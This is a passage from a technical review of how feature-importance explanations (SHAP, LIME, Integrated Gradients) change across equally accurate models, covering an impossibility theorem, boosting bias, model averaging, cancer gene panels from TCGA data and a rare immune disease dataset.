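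The deterioration data also allowed a rare check against real events, because the hospital's system recorded which vital sign triggered each warning. Among correctly predicted warnings, the top feature matched the trigger in 48% of cases for XGBoost with SHAP, 69% for the neural network with SHAP and 73% for the network with Deep Taylor Decomposition. Brankovic and colleagues add that the match rises to between 75% and 80% if they leave out patients whose top feature was administrative, such as length of stay. Leaving them out was bound to raise the figure, because an administrative feature cannot match a vital sign. These patients made up 37% of cases for XGBoost, so excluding them is enough to raise its match from 48% to 76% (0.48 / 0.63). A clinician who is told that length of stay is the main reason for a warning still doesn't know which vital sign to watch.

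### Sources of variation and how to isolate them

Each source of variation needs its own comparison, with everything else held fixed. The analyst should measure the explainer's sampling noise first, because it affects all the other comparisons unless it is removed. Whenever the model changes, the analyst should also check that performance still ties and report how closely predictions for individual patients agree.

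| Source of variation | What to change | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling in the explainer | The explainer's random seed | Trained model, patients, explanation method and its settings |
| Explainer settings | Background data or output scale | Trained model, patients and explanation method |
| Explanation method | For example, SHAP to Deep Taylor Decomposition | Trained model and patients, with enough samples for reruns to agree |
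| Randomness in training | Initial weights, data order or dropout, one at a time | Training data, architecture, training settings and explainer |
| Training settings | One setting, such as the dropout rate | Training data, architecture and explainer, with several seeds for each value |
| Training sample | The patients in the training data | Architecture, training settings, seeds and explainer |
| Architecture or model family | The architecture | Training data and explainer, with several training runs of each architecture |

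## Correlated features and the proof that no single ranking suffices

Retraining experiments show that rankings change between equally accurate models, but they don't show whether a better explanation method could prevent this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no method can prevent it when features are correlated and the ranking must meet three conditions. The proof is only a few lines long, but it is harder to establish whether its premise holds for real models and whether anyone needs all three conditions.

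### The three conditions and the proof

Let φ_j(f) be the overall importance of feature j in model f, for example its average absolute SHAP value. A ranking of the features is

- faithful to model f if it places j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f)
- stable if it is the same ranking for every model
- complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

A ranking is "faithful" here if it follows the attribution values, whether or not those values reflect what the model computes. This meaning is narrower than the one used in the rest of the literature.

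The premise is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, there are models f and g that rank them in opposite orders:

φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) and φ_k(g) > φ_j(g).

Suppose a ranking meets all three conditions. Because it is complete, it places j above k or k above j. Say it places j above k. Because it is stable, it does so for model g too. But g gives k more importance, so a ranking faithful to g must place k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places k above j instead, model f leads to the same contradiction.

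In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues call the general form of this argument a one-line observation, since a fixed ranking cannot match models that rank features differently. The theorem's interest therefore depends on its premise. As stated, the premise does not require f and g to perform equally well, so one of them could be a poor model that ranks the features in the opposite order.

If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives a second model with the same expected loss and the two attributions exchanged. If the training procedure also favours neither feature, each will receive the higher attribution half the time, apart from exact ties.

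Real features are rarely interchangeable, but a linear model shows how much room there is. Take two standardised features with correlation r, and suppose that the best model gives each a weight of 0.5. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 changes every prediction by 0.1 times the difference between the features, so the mean squared error rises by

0.1² × 2(1 − r).

This is 0.01 if r is 0.5 and 0.002 if r is 0.9. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 add the same error and reverse the ranking. With perfect correlation, as between urea and creatinine in the kidney example, the shift adds no error. If the best weights were 0.8 and 0.2, just making them equal would add nine times as much error as the shift of 0.1. Two correlated features can therefore keep their order if one clearly matters more.

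Conditional SHAP narrows the difference between the two features' attributions but doesn't remove it. Suppose r is 0.9, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and a patient has the value 1 on both features. The marginal attributions are 0.6 and 0.4, and the conditional ones are 0.51 and 0.49. Swapping the weights still reverses the order. Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem also applies to conditional attributions when two features have equal effects and symmetrical places in the causal structure. Their experiment on this point adds little, because it used the SHAP software's interventional mode, which computes marginal values.

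### Why boosting favours one feature

In boosting, each new tree fits the error left by the earlier trees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that, among correlated features, the one the first tree happens to split on gains a lasting advantage. Later trees keep splitting on it, and it receives most of the credit.

A simple calculation supports the conclusion but not quite the reasoning. Treat each tree as a small linear step on one feature, and suppose that feature A's covariance with the outcome is 0.05 higher than feature B's in the training data. The first trees choose A. Once the model has given A a total weight of c, A's covariance with the unexplained part has fallen by c and B's by rc, so A's lead is

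0.05 − c(1 − r).

Using A therefore shrinks its lead. But with a correlation of 0.9, the lead shrinks so slowly that B is not used until c reaches 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a correlation of 0.5. If the two features together should have a weight of only 0.5, A has all of it by then. In another sample of patients, B might have had the small lead and received the credit instead.

In simulated data with groups of five correlated features, importance became more concentrated as Caraker and colleagues added trees to a single model. When the correlation between features was 0.9, the rankings from a model of about 15,000 trees had an average Spearman correlation of 0.938 between runs, compared with 0.977 for averages over separately trained models. Overfitting probably explains part of this gap, since the large model was also less reproducible when the features were uncorrelated, and its prediction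 error at a feature correlation of 0.9 was 0.733, compared with 0.591 for the averaged models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* puts a number on the imbalance. If A is known, a share 1 − r² of B's variance remains. Caraker and colleagues assume that the trees divide their splits between A and B in the ratio 1 to 1 − r². Of T splits, A then gets T/(2 − r²) and B gets (1 − r²)T/(2 − r²). If importance is proportional to the number of splits,

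φ_A / φ_B = 1 / (1 − r²).

The ratio is 1/0.51, or about 2, for a correlation of 0.7, and 1/0.19, or about 5.3, for a correlation of 0.9. They compared it with the split counts of real XGBoost models:

| Correlation | Formula | Single-split trees | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |

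At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives at least twice the measured imbalance at every depth. Caraker and colleagues correct it for single-split trees by replacing r² with 0.64r², because one split of a normally distributed feature captures at most 2/π (64%) of its variance. This gives a ratio of 2.1, close to the measured 1.99. The correction does not work for trees of depth 10, which favour one feature heavily even when the correlation is low. Caraker and colleagues describe their quantitative results as order-of-magnitude predictions, which seems to overstate their accuracy for trees of depth 3.

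The imbalance can be larger in the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets some weights to exactly zero. The lasso often keeps one of two nearly identical features and drops the other, which makes the ratio infinite. If two features with a correlation of 0.3 have equal effects, the lasso will normally keep both, so Caraker and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the lasso drops one at any positive correlation.

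A random forest trains its trees separately, so no tree depends on earlier ones. In a group of m interchangeable features, each feature gets 1/m of the group's splits on average, and the ratio of any two features' importances approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The ranking can still flip, because even a tiny gap puts one feature first. But nearly equal importances give a reader some warning that the order means little, whereas a boosted model may show one large importance and one small one.

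### What the computer check covers

Caraker and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The formalisation contains 305 theorems and lemmas, and 16 axioms. The impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms, and its only premise is that two models rank the features in opposite orders.

The ratio for boosting does depend on axioms, mainly the two split counts and the assumption that importance is proportional to the number of splits. The ratio is one assumed count divided by the other, so the Lean proof verifies the algebra but not whether XGBoost behaves this way. Proportionality is also only approximate. In breast cancer data, importance per split had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.35 across features for single-split trees and 0.66 for trees of depth 6. The result for random forests is an informal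 argument outside the Lean proof.

The formal check was still worthwhile because it exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. One axiom implied that in any collection of models, each correlated feature would be the first split equally often. A collection of identical models violates this, so this balance became an explicit assumption instead.

### Breast cancer and a survey of 77 datasets

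The main real-data example is a public dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on it with different seeds. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Average area and the average number of dents in the outline have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2% of the time because their importances differ.

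Of all 435 pairs of features, 37% had a flip rate above 10%. This was partly because each seed also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. When all 50 models used the same split, the share was 23%. For neural networks it was 87%. Noise in SHAP explains little of that, since rerunning SHAP on a single network gave only 11%.

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is in 77 public datasets, mostly from a benchmark collection for machine learning. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset, changing only the seed, and compared the importance of the two features in every pair with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. A dataset counted as unstable if at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority. By this rule, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% interval of 56% to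 77%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

The 68% is the share of surveyed datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, even if that pair is near the bottom of the ranking. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes it as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes.

Caraker and colleagues also call the figure a conservative lower bound, because a sample of 20 models often misses a borderline pair. If a pair's true flip rate is 10%, the chance that at least three of 20 models disagree with the usual order is only 32%. They also give a power of about 60%, which is correct for a true rate of 15%. But the rule can also produce false alarms. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted, so a dataset with 30 such pairs, if they were independent, would have a 90% chance of at least one false alarm.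 Real pairs are not independent, so this overstates the risk, but false alarms may help explain why nearly all the larger datasets were unstable. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

The evidence for clinical data is weaker. Six of nine datasets in a healthcare group were unstable, but the group included one on software defects and one on the biodegradation of chemicals. Simulations suggest that typical clinical data would be less stable than clean benchmarks. In one, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when positive and negative cases were equal in number, and all 20 were unstable when there were five negatives for every positive. In another, deleting 10% of the values at random increased the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20.

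### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), gives up completeness. An analyst trains many models independently, averages their SHAP values, and reports a tie between features the analyst cannot separate by their averages. The model in use and its predictions stay the same.

The full procedure in the companion paper trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings and restricts each tree to 10% to 50% of the features, so that different models have to rely on different members of a correlated group. It keeps the models that perform nearly as well as the best one, selects up to 30 of them that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values.

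On the breast cancer data, the average Spearman correlation between the rankings of repeated runs was 0.376 for the best single model, 0.862 for averaging over models that differed only in their seed, 0.922 for an ordinary random forest, and 0.925 for DASH. On simulated linear data, seed averaging did as well as DASH, and Caraker and colleagues conclude that the independence of the models matters more than how they are selected.

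The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. Let Δ be the gap between their expected importances, and σ the standard deviation of the difference from one model to another. Averaging M models reduces this standard deviation to σ/√M, so the averages come out in the wrong order with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep this below 5%, Δ√M/σ must be at least 1.645, which gives

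M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ².

If the gap is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, the gap is only about 0.15σ, so M is 2.71/0.0225, or about 120. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating Δ and σ from five pilot models. But for this pair, the average difference over five models has a standard error of 0.45σ, three times the gap. The pilot would therefore be least informative for pairs with small gaps, which need the formula most.

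They report that the pair's flip rate fell from 45% with one model to 30% when averaging over 25 models and 0% when averaging over 50. The formula predicts about 14% for averages over 50 models. The zero is almost certainly an artefact, because they trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 contained the same ones.

To decide which features to report as tied, they compute

Z = |average difference| / (s/√M),

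where s is the standard deviation of the difference across the M models, and they declare a tie if Z is below 1.96. A higher value supports the order of the averages, but they also take it to mean that the ranking from a single model is stable. That does not follow. By their own formula, the share of single models that reverse the order is about Φ(−Z/√M). If Z is 2 and M is 25, this is Φ(−0.4), or 34%.

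Two features with a low Z can still differ in importance, because a test on only a few models detects only large gaps. With enough models, the test detects any real gap, so the number of ties depends partly on how much compute is available.

A screen that needs less computation uses only one model and compares how often its trees split on each feature. In the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it missed 73% of the unstable pairs. Caraker and colleagues advise treating a single model's SHAP values as reliable if the screen flags nothing, which seems unsafe with so many misses.

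Averaging also removes only some of the uncertainty. In a simulation that combined seven samples of data with seven training seeds, the seed accounted for 41% of the variance in importance under the usual single-model procedure and 16% under DASH. But the variance due to the data sample fell by only about a third. Even if an average over models trained on the same patients is stable, it may change with new patients.

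Another option is to report correlated features as a group, as Aas and colleagues proposed for Shapley values. Caraker and colleagues recommend stating the group's total importance and warning that the ranking of features within it is unstable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and also gives a positive theoretical result for attributions to groups.

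A group's total should come from adding its features' signed values for each patient before taking absolute values. If two features contribute 0.5 and −0.4 to a patient's prediction, the group contributes 0.1, but adding their absolute values would give 0.9.

### Explaining a model or describing patients

Stability, as the theorem defines it, is an odd requirement for an explanation of one model. If a hospital replaces its model with one that uses the features differently, a correct explanation should change. Caraker and colleagues accept this. They distinguish explaining a particular model from explaining what a type of model tends to learn, and they note that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. In the companion paper, they call a single model's uneven attributions legitimate and describe equal credit within a group as a chosen target.

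The average is therefore the worse explanation for some purposes. Suppose a fault in the imaging software corrupts the measurement of area. The hospital needs to know how much its own model relies on area. An average over 120 other models could obscure this, and could even fail to match any of the models averaged.

This defence fails when someone reads the ranking as a fact about patients. If almost half of the equally good models rank nucleus area above nucleus perimeter, one model's ranking is hardly evidence that perimeter is the better sign of cancer. Caraker and colleagues list four pairs of breast cancer features that published studies treat as having a stable order, and find flip rates of 28% to 48%. They conclude that any such ranking from a single model is an artefact of the training seed. This is fair for the pair at 48%, but at 28% most models agree on the order, so a single ranking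 is still weak evidence for it.

Explanations given to individuals are a harder case. In a simulation of loan decisions with 25 models, the main reason for rejection depended on the model for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants. Each reason may have been correct for the model that produced it. But an applicant could spend a year acting on one reason and then get a different one from a retrained model. A patient advised to work on a leading risk factor would face the same problem.

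### A different limit for a single model

Even if only one model matters, its attributions may not answer the question that a clinician has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, which is a mistake.)

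Suppose that a user wants to know whether the predicted risk rises or falls when one of a patient's features increases slightly. The theorem covers any class of models that is flexible enough, which includes reasonably complex neural networks. For every test that relies only on the attribution,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where both are worst-case values over the class. Random guessing does equally well. The reason is that the attribution also depends on the model's predictions for other patients. One can fix the model's behaviour near this patient and change it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value one likes.

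For example, suppose a model uses only temperature and has an average predicted risk of 0.10. It predicts 0.50 at 39.5°C, 0.45 at 40°C and 0.40 at 40.5°C. A patient at 40°C gets an attribution of 0.35 for temperature, although a slightly higher temperature would lower the predicted risk. The attribution correctly compares this patient's predicted risk with the average, but it does not show how the prediction would change if the temperature changed.

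Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on standard datasets, training ten per dataset, because a worst-case theorem could rest on contrived models that nobody would train. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output. LIME and methods based on the model's local gradient could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

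One recommended test is to change the feature and record the model's new prediction. This shows how that model responds to the change, but an equally accurate model may respond in the opposite direction. Averaging SHAP values over many models makes the ranking more stable, but the averaged values still describe a comparison with the average patient and don't predict what changing a feature would do.

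## Cancer gene panels chosen by a tuning grid

Averaging over retrained models removes much of the variation that comes from random seeds. But models also differ because of hyperparameters, the settings analysts choose before training, such as the depth of a tree or the strength of a penalty on large weights. Analysts usually choose them by trying a list of values called a grid. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows that the grid can determine which genes appear in an averaged explanation, even when it hardly changes accuracy.

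The data come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of samples from many types of cancer. The models were trained to distinguish 9,186 tumour samples from 727 samples of normal tissue taken from beside a tumour, using the activity of the 1,000 genes that varied most. Bensmail split the data into training and test sets 100 times and trained 100 logistic regressions with different penalties on each split, 10,000 models in all. The models in each split shared the same training patients, and each penalty has a single best set of weights, so differences between their explanations came from the penalty, apart from sampling noise in LIME.

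### How a penalty divides weight between correlated genes

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective, which makes a model less likely to fit noise. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Bensmail reports the inverse of the penalty's strength, C, so a low C means a strong penalty. C ranged from 0.001 to 1,000.

Squaring makes it cheaper to share weight between two similar genes than to give it all to one. Two weights of 0.5 cost 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while a single weight of 1 costs 1. Logistic regression has no simple formula for the result, but linear regression with the same penalty does. Take two standardised genes with correlation r, and let c₁ and c₂ be their covariances with the outcome. With a penalty of strength λ, the best weights satisfy

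w₁ + w₂ = (c₁ + c₂) / (1 + r + λ)

w₁ − w₂ = (c₁ − c₂) / (1 − r + λ).

If r is 0.9 and there is no penalty, the denominators are 1.9 and 0.1, so the model multiplies any small difference between the two genes by ten. A penalty of 1 raises the denominators to 2.9 and 1.1, which shrinks the sum of the weights by about a third but divides their difference by 11.

Suppose c₁ is 0.60, c₂ is 0.52, and a third gene, unrelated to the other two, has a covariance of 0.25 with the outcome.

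| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without a penalty | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.25 |
| Weight with a penalty of 1 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The top two genes would be genes 1 and 3 without the penalty, and genes 1 and 2 with it. Yet the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.97, so the models would rank patients in nearly the same order.

### Different genes at the two ends of the range

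Bensmail explained every model with both SHAP and LIME, averaging the attributions over 200 test patients who were hard for a separate random forest to classify. A clustering algorithm then divided the models in each split into two groups by the similarity of their LIME explanations. In almost every split, a single cut-off in C separated the two groups, and the median cut-off was 0.081.

The gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly penalised group, but in none for the weakly penalised group. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly penalised group and 87 for the weakly penalised group. The top-50 lists for the strongest penalties (C up to 0.016) and the weak ones (C above 0.081) still shared about 34 genes.

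The change happens gradually as C varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Ordinary tuning covers both ends of the change. For example, the automatic search in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, tries ten values of C from 0.0001 to 10,000. Without a search, the library sets C to 1 by default, which is on the weakly penalised side.

The average accuracy was 98.4%, and the strongly penalised models were more accurate by 0.21 percentage points. Bensmail counts this as a tie because it is within the tolerance of one point. That tolerance seems generous for such an easy task. Calling every sample a tumour would be 92.7% accurate, and the models were wrong about only 1.6% of samples, so 0.21 points is about an eighth of their errors. The strongly penalised group was also more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the two groups would not tie.

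Models from opposite groups still gave the same label 99.0% of the time, and their predicted probabilities differed by 0.025 on average. Agreement may have been lower for the 200 patients used for the explanations, since these were the hard cases.

Two further results favour the genes of the strongly penalised models. Bensmail trained boosted trees on the same data with different seeds, and the trees consistently selected 13 of the 16 genes specific to strong penalties but neither of the two specific to weak ones. Bensmail also compared tumour and normal samples within each of 30 collection sites. Ten of the twelve genes typical of strong penalties differed in the same direction at most sites, compared with five of the twelve typical of weak penalties. Bensmail does not conclude that the strongly penalised models are biologically better, but these results and the models' higher accuracy are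 a modest reason to prefer their genes.

Published studies of proteins in tissue also report less HMGCS2 in colorectal tumours than in normal tissue, which makes HMGCS2 a plausible marker of cancer. Bensmail found no matched comparison for CCK.

Correlation between genes may cause the change along the range, but this is still uncertain. When Bensmail replaced the genes with 50 or 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of genes, the explanations became almost identical. Bensmail cautions that this step also discards most of the directions in which samples can differ. But according to the formulas above, the penalty matters most in these directions, because the difference between two highly correlated genes varies little from patient to patient. The result is therefore consistent with correlation being the cause, but does not prove it.

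The formulas also suggest why weak penalties gave less reproducible lists. A model that magnifies small differences between correlated genes also magnifies sampling error in those differences. With weak penalties, 30 genes reached the top 50 in at least 70% of splits, compared with 45 with the strongest penalties.

### The researcher who averages over the grid

Bensmail tested the effect of averaging such explanations by simulating 50 researchers. Each simulated researcher drew ten of the 100 splits and took ten values of C between 0.01 and 10, which gave 100 models. The researcher then scaled the models' explanations to equal length, averaged them and reported the 50 genes with the largest averages.

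Bensmail measures how far a single model supports such a panel. If P is the set of genes in the panel and T_i is the set of top genes of model i, the panel's provenance is

prov(P) = max over i of |P ∩ T_i| / |P|.

A value of 1 means that one model's list contains the whole panel. The average was 0.82 with LIME, or 41 of 50 genes, and 42 genes with SHAP. But with SHAP, two models from the same group typically shared 46 to 48 of their top 50 genes, so the panel overlapped less with its closest model than those models did with each other.

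None of the 50 panels included HMGCS2. Only one of the ten values of C was at or below 0.016, so too few models ranked the gene highly for it to enter a panel. The LIME figures show that moving the grid changed the result.

| Centre of the grid | C of the closest model (median) | Share of 11 genes specific to the strongest penalties | Share of 4 genes specific to weak penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
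| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.0327 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 16% | 100% |

The Spearman correlation between the grid's centre and the C of the closest model was 0.92 over seven grid positions and 350 simulated researchers. Part of this correlation arises because the closest model must be one of the researcher's own, and those models move with the grid. The ordinary correlation on a log scale was 0.88, but picking one of the researcher's models at random would give about 0.72. The last two columns of the table are better evidence that the grid determines the content of the panel.

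The effect on laboratory work depends on how much the grids differ. Bensmail compared the ten leading candidate genes from grids centred at 0.01 and at 10, after removing 25 genes that all the models shared. The two shortlists had an average of only 2.4 genes in common, although the models' mean accuracies differed by 0.06 points. But shortlists from the original grid and scikit-learn's default range had 7.9 genes in common. Two researchers using conventional grids would therefore mostly follow up the same genes, and both would probably miss HMGCS2.

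The simulation also represents only one way of averaging. The simulated researchers averaged signed SHAP values over a grid, so positive and negative attributions could cancel, whereas several of the published workflows that Bensmail cites average absolute values over cross-validation folds. Keeping only the genes that recur in many models did not solve the problem. Requiring a gene to be in the top 50 of at least 70% of the models gave a panel of 24 genes, all of them on one model's list, but the panel included none of the 11 genes specific to the strongest penalties.

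### A combination that no fitted model contains

An averaged panel can also mix genes that no single model ranks highly together. Bensmail identified 18 genes characteristic of strong penalties and four characteristic of weak ones, calculated the share of each set that a panel contained, and used the smaller share as the panel's score. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the panel scored higher than any of the 100 models behind it. The median score was 67% for the panels and 56% for each researcher's best model. That is 12 of the 18 genes compared with 10, so the typical panel included only about two more than a single model did.

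Bensmail objects that such a panel does not explain any model of known accuracy. For logistic regression, a researcher could easily fix this by averaging the models' weights and testing the accuracy of the resulting model. Shapley values combine linearly, so within one split, the average of the models' SHAP values on the log-odds scale exactly explains this averaged model. Scaling the explanations first only changes how much each model counts in the average. Over ten splits, the match would be approximate because the patients differ.

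Lewis and Kemp (2021) used gene activity in 915 TCGA tumours to predict resistance to radiotherapy. Bensmail rebuilt their procedure and repeated it on 20 random divisions of the patients, each with 183 test patients. Any two refits shared about 80% of their training patients, but on average only about nine of their top 50 genes.

Bensmail averaged the absolute SHAP values of the 20 refits and took the top 50 genes as a panel, which is not the one Lewis and Kemp published. The closest refit had 23 of these genes in its own top 50, and no gene was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. The lack of a gene common to all 20 lists is less striking than the low overlap, because even a gene with a 90% chance of reaching each list would appear on all 20 only 12% of the time. The average gene in the panel appeared on 7.4 of the 20 lists, which is more informative.

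The disagreement came from the models rather than the choice of patients used to explain them. When Bensmail explained one refit on two separate groups of 40 patients, the top-50 lists shared about 47 genes, compared with about ten for two refits explained on the same 40 patients.

The refits had AUCs from 0.745 to 0.883, so they did not clearly tie. But with 183 test patients, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03 or more, and chance could produce most of that range. This experiment also varied the training patients, whereas the earlier one varied only the penalty. The results therefore show how little a single model may resemble the average, but not how much of the difference comes from tuning.

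### Different model families on TCGA data

In *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*, Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of model on five datasets drawn wholly or partly from TCGA. One task was to distinguish breast tumours from healthy breast tissue in 1,384 samples with 14,373 genes. They ranked the genes with Integrated Gradients, then replaced the lowest-ranked genes with reference values to estimate how many of the top genes each model needed to keep its predictions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the two classes.

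| Model | Balanced accuracy | Genes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 99.7% | about 70 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 99.2% | about 3,600 |
| Fully connected neural network | 99.4% | about 1,400 |
| Graph neural network | 99.1% | about 2,700 |

The L1 penalty, used in the lasso, removes many genes from the model. Changing only the type of penalty changed the number of genes much more than switching from the L2 regression to either neural network did. XGBoost used 22 genes in total and reached 98.3%.

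The top-ranked genes also differed between models, although those for the logistic regressions and the fully connected network tended to be similar. Some of the differences come from the explanation method. Bontonou and colleagues ranked XGBoost's genes by how much each gene reduced the model's error during training, and the same L2 regression gave different lists when they ranked genes by weight instead of by Integrated Gradients.

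Such disagreement is unsurprising when so many genes are informative. About 90% of the genes in the breast data differed significantly between tumours and healthy tissue, and models trained only on the 100 lowest-ranked genes still achieved the best balanced accuracy. A low rank therefore does not mean that a gene is unrelated to cancer. But the ease of the task cannot fully explain the disagreement, because predicting resistance to radiotherapy was much harder and the lists disagreed more.

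The problem predates these models. Drier and Domany (2011), in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer*, call it well documented that gene lists for predicting the course of breast cancer overlap little or not at all. Supporters of the lists had argued that different genes could represent the same biological processes, but Drier and Domany found significant agreement between two prominent lists only on cell proliferation. Bensmail likewise found no biological process that distinguished strongly from weakly penalised models in most splits. However, a test on 50 of 1,000 genes could easily miss a small group.

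### When an average is the right explanation

Caraker and colleagues use DASH to argue for averaging across models, because a single model's ranking may depend on its seed. Bensmail shows that the average itself may depend on the tuning grid. Both can be true despite the apparent conflict, because averaging more models makes the result more precise without determining which models belong in the average.

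Suppose that one gene has an importance of 3 in strongly penalised models and 1 in weakly penalised ones, while a second gene always has an importance of 2. If a share p of the models has a strong penalty, the first gene's average importance is

3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

It ranks above the second gene only if p is more than one half. Training a thousand more models on the same grid would give a better estimate of 1 + 2p but would not determine what p should be.

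The full DASH procedure has the same dependence, because the user specifies the range from which it draws its random settings, according to the algorithm in Caraker and colleagues' paper on first-mover bias. Its performance filter would not remove the problem, because models from both ends of the range would usually pass with Bensmail's tolerance of one percentage point. A stricter tolerance would remove many of the weakly penalised models and bring genes such as HMGCS2 back into the average.

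Caraker and colleagues are right about averaging if the question is which features a training procedure tends to use. But the procedure includes the grid, so a paper that reports the average should also report which settings went into it and how often each was used. Bensmail, who has filed patent applications on the method behind the study, accepts averaging only on this condition.

Bensmail's objection is decisive if a hospital wants to explain its own model. For this purpose, Caraker and colleagues also advise reporting the deployed model's SHAP values, with a warning that they may be unstable.

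A single model or a single average is not enough for a laboratory deciding which genes to study. The average hid HMGCS2, and a weakly penalised model would have hidden it too. Listing the leading genes separately for strong and weak penalties would have revealed both HMGCS2 and CCK, much as the range of a feature's importance across many good models shows more than its mean. Testing whether either gene influences tumour growth would require experiments on cells or tissue, which neither Bensmail nor Bontonou and colleagues carried out.

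## A rare immune disease: importance reported over many models

Listing the leading genes separately for strong and weak penalties is a simple case of a broader approach. An analyst examines the whole Rashomon set, rather than explaining only the best model, and reports where the nearly best models agree and differ. *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to haemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis (HLH), a rare syndrome of extreme inflammation that is almost always fatal without treatment.

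Infections, cancers and autoimmune diseases can all trigger HLH, and the organs it affects vary from patient to patient, so its outcome is hard to predict. The researchers used 19 variables on 101 adults from a Polish database to predict whether a patient would survive for six months after diagnosis. Surviving that long is a good sign that treatment has worked.

### Ten models for 101 patients

They trained support vector machines, decision trees, random forests and boosted trees with many different settings. The best model was a random forest with an AUC of 0.81 on the test patients. Five other random forests and four boosted models had an AUC above 0.77, so the tolerance was about 0.04. No support vector machine or single tree came that close. (The paper lists these ten models but then counts nine.)

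With so few patients, this tie is weak evidence of equal performance. Even if the test set had included all 101 patients and half of them had died, an AUC of 0.81 would have a standard error of about 0.04, as large as the tolerance. The actual test set was smaller, so models may have passed or failed by chance, and some of the rejected support vector machines may be as good as the winning model.

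To compare the models, the researchers used partial dependence profiles, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. For each value z, the analyst sets feature j to z for every patient, leaves the other features alone and averages the predictions:

g(z) = (1/n) Σ f(x_i with feature j set to z).

The Profile Disparity Index (PDI) is the share of the feature's range over which two profiles slope in different directions. If g₁′ and g₂′ are the slopes of the profiles at m points z_i,

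PDI = (1/m) × (number of points where sign g₁′(z_i) ≠ sign g₂′(z_i)).

The PDI is 0 if the profiles always rise and fall together and 1 if they never do. Height and steepness do not affect it, so two linear models with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 have a PDI of 0. Unlike a ranking by average absolute SHAP value, the PDI detects effects in opposite directions.

However, a flat stretch has a slope of zero, which counts as a different sign from a rise. Suppose platelet counts range from 0 to 400 billion per litre. In one model, predicted survival rises over the whole range, and in another it rises up to 100 and then stays level. The PDI between the two profiles is 0.75, the same as if the second profile fell beyond 100. In tests on artificial profiles, Kobylińska and colleagues also found high values when they compared a stepped profile with a straight line that followed the same trend.

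The selection procedure starts with the most accurate model. At each step, it adds the model whose profiles differ most, on average over all features, from those of the models already selected. For HLH, it selected the best random forest and two boosted models. The best forest differed more from every boosted model than from any other forest.

The three models disagreed most about platelets and activated partial thromboplastin time (APTT), a measure of how long blood takes to clot, with a PDI above 0.5 for both. All three predicted higher risk at platelet counts below 20 billion per litre, when patients can bleed to death. At higher counts, the forest's predictions soon levelled off, while the boosted models' predictions kept changing with the count. At least part of the high PDI for platelets therefore comes from this plateau, not from the models assigning opposite effects to the same count.

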